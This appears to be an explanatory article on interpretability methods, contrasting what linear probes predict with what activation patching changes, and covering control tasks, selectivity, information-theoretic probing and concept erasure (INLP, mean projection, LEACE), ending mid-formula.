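# Probing and activation patching: grouping a network's activations by what they predict and by what they change

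## What do a probe and a patch each treat as the same activation?

Probing and activation patching are methods for studying a neural network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at its internal points as it turns an input into an output. A probe is a separate, usually very simple classifier that predicts a label from stored activations, leaving the network unchanged. Patching measures what an activation changes by replacing the activation at one point in a run with the activation from another run and letting the network continue from there.

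Probing treats two activations as the same if they predict the same thing, while patching treats them as the same if putting either one into the network has the same effect on the output. These rules can group the same activations differently, and it is easy to mistake a result about one grouping for a result about the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and found that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger causal conclusion than the method behind them supports.

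### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which first split input text into tokens. These may be whole words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. OLMo 3 32B has 64 layers and uses vectors of 5,120 numbers, so a 20-token prompt produces 1,280 vectors, one for each token position after each layer.

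Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers pass information through it.

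Each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads work in parallel and move information to each token position from that position and earlier ones. The MLP then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities at the last position determine the next token.

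A site is the place whose activation a researcher probes or patches. It may be the residual stream at one layer and one token position, the output of a single attention head, or a subspace, meaning certain directions within a vector. The context is everything else in the same run that can affect the output without passing through the site. If the site is the residual stream at the fifth token after layer 24, for instance, the context includes the residual streams at the other tokens after layer 24. If the site is the entire layer at every position, no context remains. Patching an entire layer with activations from another input therefore gives exactly the output that input would have given, so the experiment reveals little, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Researchers mostly choose smaller sites, which leave paths from the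 input to the output that bypass the site.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activation at some site predicts the part of speech of the current word. She runs the network on text tagged with parts of speech and stores the activation at that site for each tagged word. She then trains a classifier to predict the tag from the activation, using some of the words, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

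The most common classifier is linear. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as logits = Wh + b, where h is the activation, W is a matrix of learned weights with one row per class, and b is a list of learned offsets. The logits are one score per class, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. A standard normalisation turns the scores into probabilities. Probing was first used to diagnose what a simple classifier could recover at each layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes its more recent use in safety monitors, which flag deception or high-stakes interactions from a model's activations.

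Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and, during the run, added a vector to the activations of one of them. They used a linear probe, a nine-way logistic regression, to predict which sentence's activations they had changed from only the residual stream at the prompt's last token. They trained the probe on 288 labelled trials at a time and tested it on passages outside the training set.

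This probe is a linear classifier whose weight matrix W has nine rows and acts on vectors of 5,120 numbers, so at least 5,111 independent directions in the vector have no influence on the scores. If two activations differ only along those directions, the probe gives them identical predictions, however far apart they are, and so treats them as the same activation.

A probe's grouping also depends on the label it is trained to predict. Zhang and McCoy trained separate probes for the subject, the verb and the object of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", all on the activation at the full stop. A perfect subject probe would group that sentence's activation with the one for "the actor will see the linguist", while a perfect object probe would separate them.

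### Carrying out a patch

Patching needs two prompts and a way to overwrite the network's internal values during a run. The procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is roughly as follows.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" (the source) and "The Colosseum is in" (the destination).
2. Choose a site, run the source prompt, and save the activation there.
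3. Run the destination prompt, overwrite the activation at the site with the saved one, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the destination prompt, for instance by the change in the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
5. Repeat for other sites.

Activations outside the patched site still come from the destination prompt, except where later computations take the patched activation as an input. If the output moves towards "Paris", the patched activation was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 activation at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

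Activation patching has several other names, including interchange intervention and causal tracing. Its notation comes from causal inference, where do(A = a) means that an experimenter sets A to the value a, whatever value A would otherwise have taken, while A = a means only that A turned out to have that value.

### Partitions and equivalence relations

A partition of a set divides it into groups so that every member belongs to exactly one group. One way to produce a partition is to give a rule for when two members count as equivalent. The rule must be an equivalence relation, which requires three things: every member is equivalent to itself; if a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a; and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. Each equivalence relation on a set corresponds to exactly one partition of it, and vice versa.

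Having the same value of some quantity always meets the three conditions, but having nearly the same value may not. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.54, and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58. The definitions below therefore require exact equality, even though real experiments work with estimates and need some tolerance. Activations in the same group need not be close together in space, and close neighbours can be in different groups.

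### Two ways to average over the context

Inputs x come from a stated distribution, such as a set of prompts with a probability for each. Each input fixes both the activation at the site, A = a(x), and the context, R = r(x). The output, Y = g(A, R), depends on both. For simplicity, Y is the network's top-ranked answer, so g returns a single answer for each pair of activation and context.

Prediction concerns P(Y | A = a). To estimate it, collect all the ordinary runs in which the site happens to have the activation a, and count how often each output occurs. In symbols:

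P(Y = y | A = a) = Σᵣ P(R = r | A = a) · [g(a, r) = y]

The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all possible contexts r.

Effect concerns P(Y | do(A = a)). To estimate it, draw inputs from the whole distribution, put a into the site in every run, and count the outputs again:

P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = Σᵣ P(R = r) · [g(a, r) = y]

The two formulas differ only in that the one for prediction weights each context by how often it accompanies a, while the one for effect weights it by how often it occurs at all. These weights can differ because the same input produces both the activation and the context. In causal inference, the input is called a confounder, a common cause of the site's activation and the output. A single patch, with one source and one destination, supplies one term of the sum for effect, so a researcher needs many destinations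 to estimate the full sum.

The observational partition puts two activations a and a′ in the same group when P(Y = y | A = a) = P(Y = y | A = a′) for every possible output y. The causal partition puts them in the same group when P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = P(Y = y | do(A = a′)) for every y.

These definitions come from work on images. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) studies which features of an image cause a behaviour in the person or system that sees it, and allows for hidden variables that influence both the image and the behaviour. In its running example, one hidden coin toss decides whether the image contains a vertical bar, and another decides whether it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour becomes more likely if the image contains a horizontal bar. It also becomes more likely if the coin for the vertical bar came up heads, but that influence does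 not go through the image. Both bars help to predict the behaviour, so their four combinations can form four observational groups. Painting a vertical bar into an image does not change the coin toss, though, so there are only two causal groups: images with a horizontal bar and images without one. The causal partition here merges observational groups and splits none, and the paper's causal coarsening theorem shows that this is the normal case under its assumptions.

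In a network, the activation takes the place of the image, the context takes the place of the hidden variables, and the network's output takes the place of the behaviour. Both partitions depend on which output is being considered. Chalupka and colleagues point out that a barometer's needle predicts the weather without affecting it, yet seeing the needle may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

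Joshi and colleagues draw the same distinction for a model that refuses certain requests. If refusals are more common among runs with certain activations at a layer, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. To conclude that the layer influences refusal, she has to set the activation and see whether the refusal rate changes.

### The label partition

Neither formula contains a label from outside the network, such as a part of speech, though most probes are trained to predict one. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes a model that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts part-of-speech tags from that model's activations. The tags come from a separate annotated dataset and may be unrelated to the model's task.

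Such a probe requires a third partition, the label partition. If Z is the outside label, this partition puts a and a′ in one group when P(Z | A = a) = P(Z | A = a′). A trained probe approximates this partition as far as its form and training data allow. The label partition can cut across the observational one. For example, suppose the label is part of speech and the model classifies sentiment. The activations for "delightful" and "dreadful" share a part of speech but predict opposite outputs, while those for "delightful" and "delight" differ in part of speech and may predict the same output.

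Rubin and colleagues found that a probe can decode a label almost perfectly from a model's activations before the model's answers reflect that label. They tested whether the probe and the model could each identify which of nine sentences had been altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right in 98.3% of trials, while the model was right in 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right in 99.1% of trials and the model in 89.6%.

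Some probes are trained to predict the network's own output. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) lists several that predict whether a model will refuse a request or what its final answer will be, and the probes in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predict the final answer from activations while the model is still writing its reasoning. The choice of target matters most when the model is wrong. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a probe trained on Qwen3-8B's own answers to multiple-choice questions. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

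The gap is sometimes narrower. For *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained some probes on harmfulness labels from existing datasets and others on whether the model's own response was harmful, then used both to predict harmful responses. For Qwen3-14B, the two kinds of probe scored about 96 and 97 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The dataset labels were a good stand-in for the model's behaviour in this case, though the method doesn't guarantee this.

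An ordinary probe and a patch usually differ in both target and procedure. The probe predicts an outside label from an observed activation, while the patch sets the activation to test its effect on the network's output. If the probe succeeds and the patch has no effect, either difference could be the reason.

### An unread copy

The three partitions all differ in the following very small network. The input determines a single bit R, which equals 1 for 30% of inputs, and the network outputs R. An earlier layer also writes a copy of R to the site, but no later computation uses the copy. So A = R in every ordinary run, and the output function is g(a, r) = r.

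A probe on the site predicts the output perfectly. Whenever A = 1, R is also 1, so P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 1, and likewise P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0. The activations 0 and 1 therefore form two separate observational groups.

Now put a 1 into the site in every run. R keeps whatever value the input gave it, and the output follows R:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.7 · 0 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.3

Putting in a 0 gives the same sum and the same 0.3. Both activations have the same effect, so they form one causal group. Each individual patch also leaves its run's output unchanged, so averaging does not hide any individual effects.

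A second network is identical except that its output depends on the copy and ignores the context, so g(a, r) = a. Patching in a 1 always makes the output 1, and patching in a 0 always makes it 0, so there are two causal groups. In both networks, A and Y are both 1 in 30% of ordinary runs and both 0 in the rest. A probe would have the same training data for either network, so no improvement to the probe could distinguish them.

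We can add an outside label to the network with the unread copy by letting the site hold a second bit, F, which records whether the prompt is in French. F is independent of R, and no later computation uses F. The site now has four possible activations. A language probe sorts them into two groups by F, while predicting the output sorts them into two groups by R. Patching treats all four as the same, because P(Y = 1) stays at 0.3 whichever one is patched in.

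A probe retrained to predict Y is perfectly accurate, yet the patch changes nothing. This mismatch comes entirely from the difference between observing an activation and setting it. The language probe is also perfectly accurate, but a researcher who trained only that probe might attribute the mismatch to the label, since the prompt's language doesn't affect this output.

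## Does an accurate probe show that the network represents the label?

In the small network above, the language probe only had to read one bit. On a real network, a probe trained on nearly a million labelled words can learn a lot from the labels themselves. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, most English words nearly always take the same tag. If "beautiful" was in the training data, the probe can predict "adjective" from an activation that identifies the word, even if the activation contains no other information about grammar.

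### Giving each word a random label

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. A control task has the same inputs and set of labels as the real task, but gives each word a fixed, randomly chosen label. They used the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text, to build a control task for part-of-speech tagging as follows.

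1. For every distinct word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Put that tag on every occurrence of the word, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a probe on the same activations as before, with the random tags as labels, and measure its accuracy on the test data.

"Run" might be tagged as an adjective and "the" as a plural noun, regardless of the words around them. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its activation and use the tag it memorized for that word in training. It has no basis for predicting the tags of words that weren't in its training data.

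Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of an embedding layer, which computes a vector for each word regardless of context. These are their results for the first recurrent layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
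| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, using only 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The six probes are within 0.3 points of each other on the real tags but almost 30 points apart on the random ones. Shrinking a probe's single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random tags, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not help here and lowered the selectivity of the probe with two large hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

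Simple probes can also miss information. Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. The simplest probe got 89.0% of these right and the one with two hidden layers got 93.9%, which suggests that the simplest probe can't extract some of the information about sentence structure.

A control task groups activations by an arbitrary function of the word. A probe that reproduces such a grouping with 92.8% accuracy could probably reproduce almost any grouping that depends only on the word, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. They may still be organised that way, since low selectivity shows only that the probe could have reached high accuracy even if they were not.

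High selectivity does not show that the network uses the label. Both accuracies measure how well a probe predicts labels from outside the network, and neither measurement involves the layers after the site. In the small network with the unread copy, the site's two bits could not identify individual words, so a control probe would do badly. The language probe would therefore be highly selective, even though patching those bits would not change the network's output.

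Selectivity can be negative for a label that the activations do carry. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was below zero at all 19 points for two labels: a word's distance from the word it depends on, and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. These labels depend mostly on the rest of the sentence, while a linear probe can easily read the word's identity from the residual stream, so the random labels were easier to predict. Selectivity for both labels still rose steadily during training.

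### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe's accuracy there comes partly from identifying words.

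Accuracy minus selectivity gives the linear probe's score on the random tags, which was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. The score was 75.7% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word embeddings. All three cases used the same type of probe, so these differences come from the activations. Only the probe can learn the random mapping, but how well it learns depends on how clearly the activations identify each word.

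Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by resetting the weights of GPT-2, a transformer language model, to random values. Accuracy on random tags fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. It fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for their own method, which trains vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

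This made it hard to rank the methods. On the trained GPT-2, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three (19.8, against 24.4 and 40.8), which would suggest that it learns the most by itself. But with a randomised GPT-2, it scored 13.1% on the real tags, close to the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, while the other two methods scored 38.8% and 47.9%. A method can therefore have low selectivity because it is good at using what the trained network provides, including the identity of each word.

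### The sentence already contains the information

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection. They argued that if probing is meant to measure how much information an activation holds about a label, it doesn't matter whether the activation represents the label or the probe learns the task.

Their measure is mutual information. Let T be a word's tag and R its activation. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. The information that R holds about T is

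I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The network computes the activation R from the sentence S, and no computation on S can add information about the label T, so R holds at most as much information about T as S does. If the network is injective, meaning that it never produces the same activation from two different inputs, then someone with unlimited computing power could recover S from R. R then also holds at least as much information about T as S does, so I(T; R) = I(T; S).

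The label partition defined earlier has the same problem. If every activation comes from exactly one input, the partition just groups the inputs by their labels. This grouping is the same for every injective layer, even in an untrained network, so we would learn about the language from a perfect probe but nothing about the network. Differences between layers appear only when the probe is limited in some way.

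Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns the tag a word had in the training data and gives new words the most common tag. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. A control task also removes real ambiguity by always giving the same tag to a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb.

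They preferred to train the strongest probes they could and compare a network's activations with a simpler source of information. In English, the uncertainty about the tag started at 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits given the activations of BERT, a transformer that reads the whole sentence at once, and to 0.39 bits given fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

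In theory the Turkish result is impossible, because BERT's activation determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. But the probe had about 38,000 training words, too few for it to learn to extract everything the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract a label, though they did not offer one.

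### Measuring ease of extraction

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that mutual information is the wrong target. An encrypted document holds the same information about its topic as the original, but without the key it is far less useful. They used a measure that counts only what a chosen family of probes V can extract:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest average prediction loss that probes in the family V can reach from R, and H_V(T) is the lowest they can reach without R. The measure equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, but if V contains only linear probes, the measure can differ between two layers that hold the same information. The choice of V is therefore a hypothesis about how the network stores the label.

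To control for word identity, they trained one probe on the word's context-free embedding alone and another on that embedding together with the layer's activation. The difference in performance is what the activation adds beyond the word itself. This suits the label partition better than subtracting a control score, because it doesn't lower the layer's score for making words easy to identify.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease by the length of a message. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent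 so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. If the activations have a simple relationship to the labels, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the message is short.

For ELMo's first recurrent layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The message took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their message was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. The random tags take longer messages because the probe needs many examples to memorise thousands of arbitrary word-tag pairs, even when its final accuracy is high.

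These methods can also help determine which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech. The description lengths in this table come from a variant in which the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly.

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe (%) | 97.2 | 96.6 | Hewitt and Liang |
| Selectivity of a linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | Hewitt and Liang |
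| Description length (kilobits; shorter means easier) | 85 | 103 | Voita and Titov |
| Information beyond the word itself (bits) | 0.22 | 0.20 | Hewitt and colleagues |

Of the four measures, only selectivity favours the second layer, and only because that layer scores lower on random tags. The first layer's lead shrinks once word identity is accounted for. Hewitt and colleagues put it at 0.04 bits when they subtracted the word embedding's score, and at 0.02 bits with their conditional method. Word identity therefore explains part of the difference between the layers, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, but not all of it.

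How easily a probe can extract a label has some bearing on whether the network uses it, because later layers are also limited in how they can read an activation. Pimentel and colleagues gave this as the best argument for simple probes, which may reveal whether information is in a form that later computations can easily use. Such probes don't show whether those computations do use it.

### Labels the task does not need

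In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a given property was useless, then checked whether a probe could find it anyway. Their main task was natural language inference, which involves classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs.

To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both sentences had main verbs in the past tense. They did the same for singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and singular objects (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained other models on equally large samples of the full dataset, where the property varied. They then trained and tested the probes on separate sentences in which the property took both values. No word that carried the property appeared in both the probes' training and test data,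 so memorising those words could not help.

For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, the probes' accuracies were as follows, with 50% as chance:

| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which the networks had inherited from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to 63.8% where tense had varied and 63.1% where it had not, still above chance and again almost equal. However, automatic rules sorted the sentences, and for tense they agreed with existing labels only 89.4% of the time, so tense probably varied in some of the data meant to hold it constant.

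An artificial task avoids this weakness. Each input was a pair of strings made of the letters a, b and c, and the correct answer was "entailed" if both strings began with the same letter. The letter c appeared at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so it was unrelated to the answer. The network reached 100% accuracy on the task, yet a probe on its sentence vectors predicted whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, against 50.2% for always giving the most common answer. Smaller networks solved the task equally well but encoded the c less reliably, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason the network encoded it.

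The network's design also lets us predict what a patch would do. The network computes a separate vector for each string, and the first string can influence the answer only through its vector. Replacing that vector with another string's vector must therefore give the network's answer for the new pair. Since the network answers correctly, the result should depend only on the first letters. The causal partition of these vectors then has two groups, one for strings that start with a and one for strings that start with b, and the probe for c divides each group.

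### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies still use random labels for words. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for part-of-speech tagging in six languages. For every language except Igbo, which has little text in the models' training data, selectivity was positive at every layer of the seven models they tested. They could not use the method for classifying news articles by topic, because each label belongs to a whole text, so they compared their topic probes with probes trained on the activations of an untrained network.

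Other studies assign random labels according to whatever else a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that use activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether a patch will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the label changes within a sequence, so the control swaps entire series of labels between sequences. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while real probes scored at least 99.97%.

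A simpler and weaker control shuffles the labels separately for each example. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), this reduced the average accuracy of probes on a three-way label to 33.2%, almost exactly chance. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) applies the same check to models that process images and text. Hewitt and Liang distinguished such labels from the ones in their own control because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new examples, so even a very large probe should score at chance on held-out data. The check can therefore catch errors such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it can't show whether a probe is memorising words.

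Random labels also can't show whether the label can be predicted from surface features of the text. To test this, *Excess Separability* (2026) adds the strongest classifier that the researchers can build from surface differences between the texts, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the input.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses selectivity to decide whether a label counts as decodable. On an object-colour task, a probe on a Llama model had the right answer among its top ten in 82.4% of cases, compared with 88.2% for the control probe. The control probe scored higher in all six models, so the study counted none of them as decodable. This prevents a false positive, but Wang and colleagues' negative scores show that a label can fail such a test and still be present.

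*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, recommends that every probing study report a control task. It treats a successful probe as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses about what the network uses. To test those hypotheses, it recommends patching or amnesic probing, which removes a label's information from the activations and measures how the network's behaviour changes.

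## What happens to behaviour when decodable information is erased?

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the technique of that name and applied it to BERT. They erased a label's information from each token's vector after the last layer, then had BERT predict the word at that position from the edited vector. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that BERT had relied on the label, and no fall would suggest that it had not.

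### Projecting out a probe's directions

The edit has to change the activations so that no linear probe can predict the label from them. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had introduced to remove information such as gender from word vectors.

1. Train a linear classifier with weight matrix W to predict the label from the activations.
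2. Find the nullspace of W, which contains every vector x for which Wx = 0. Moving an activation along these directions has no influence on the classifier's scores.
3. Project every activation onto the nullspace. This removes the part of the activation that the classifier was using.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat until the classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

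A classifier for two classes needs only one direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the projection is

x → x − (w · x) w

The dot product w · x measures how far x extends along w, and the formula subtracts that component from x. One round of subtraction is rarely enough, because other directions can also partly predict the label. Elazar and colleagues stopped once accuracy was within one percentage point of the majority baseline, the accuracy from always guessing the most common label.

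Each round of erasure removes up to one direction per class, so erasing a label with many classes can remove many directions. Dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object, have 41 classes. Erasing them took 18 rounds and removed 738 directions from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 dimensions.

### Six properties of words

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties, one at a time: dependency labels, fine part-of-speech tags, coarse part-of-speech tags, named entities (whether a word belongs to the name of a person, place or other entity), whether a word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. Before any edit, BERT predicted the word correctly 94.12% of the time on the data for the first three properties and 94.00% on the data for the others. The results below are in per cent, except for the number of directions.

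| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions | After erasure, with the label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
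| Named entity | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Almost any edit to an activation can reduce accuracy, so the first control removes the same number of directions at random. For coarse part of speech, erasure lowered accuracy by 32 points and the random control lowered it by only 4, so most of the loss came from the particular directions INLP chose. For dependency labels, erasure lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82.

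In the second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the label by attaching a vector of 32 numbers that indicated it to each erased activation, then retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop. Adding the label to unedited activations raised accuracy 3 or 4 points above normal, so a full recovery would be about 97% or 98%. Accuracy reached that level for coarse part of speech but only 73.78% for dependency labels, which means that INLP had removed much else along with the dependency labels. Elazar and colleagues decided against control tasks with random word labels because erasing those labels removes the word's identity, which BERT needs to predict the word.

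Information about phrase boundaries is like the unread copy in the small network described earlier. A probe finds phrase starts with 85.12% accuracy, yet word prediction improved slightly, to 94.21%, after this information was erased.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy does not show how important a property is to the task. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss from erasure is about −0.09, with a p-value of 0.871. This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a correlation must be beyond about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Raw accuracy is also hard to compare across properties. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy of the six but is only 7 points above its majority baseline. Subtracting each probe's baseline from its accuracy raises the correlation to 0.77.

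Ranking the properties by loss also gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, from dependency labels down to phrase ends. The importance ranking may therefore partly reflect how much of the vector INLP deleted. The result for phrase boundaries does not depend on that ranking.

### Predicting a hidden word

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly needed to preserve the word's identity. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word replaced by a mask marker, as in BERT's training. Without erasure, BERT's accuracy on this task was 56.98% on the data for the first three properties and 57.71% on the rest.

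Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy to 33.28%, compared with 54.55% after random removal. Named entities still mattered, with 48.39% accuracy after erasure and 56.88% after random removal. Erasing phrase starts and ends now lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did. For dependency labels, the directions from 20 rounds of INLP added up to 820, more than the vector has dimensions, so some must have overlapped. Accuracy was 4.67% after both erasure and random removal, because neither left any usable information in the vector.

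After part-of-speech information was erased, BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions fell from 78.01% to 4.28%, and its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell from 82.29% to 16.64%. Its accuracy on nouns fell less, from 42.91% to 34.26%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "say" instead of "of". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb in 200 cases before erasure and 3,982 afterwards. General damage to the vector would not obviously produce this pattern, so the pattern supports the claim that BERT uses part of speech to choose between function words and content words.

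### Erasing the difference between class means

INLP needs many rounds because each classifier looks for a direction that separates the classes, which may not be the direction whose removal would make them inseparable. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed a single projection based on class means. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two classes, and let δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Mean projection is

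x → x − [(δ · x) / (δ · δ)] δ

Mean projection has the same form as one round of INLP, but it projects out δ, the difference between the two class means, instead of the classifier's direction. Afterwards the two classes have the same mean. If INLP projects out a unit vector w that is not parallel to δ, the means still differ by δ − (w · δ) w, and the next classifier can use that difference. In removing gender from word vectors, one mean projection hid the gender label about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

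*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that information about the classes is linearly erased, meaning that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation. The proof covers every convex loss function, including the usual ones for training linear probes. For such a loss, a linear probe's average loss is at least as large as it would be if every activation were replaced by its class mean. If the class means are equal, this replacement makes every activation identical, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess.

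Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

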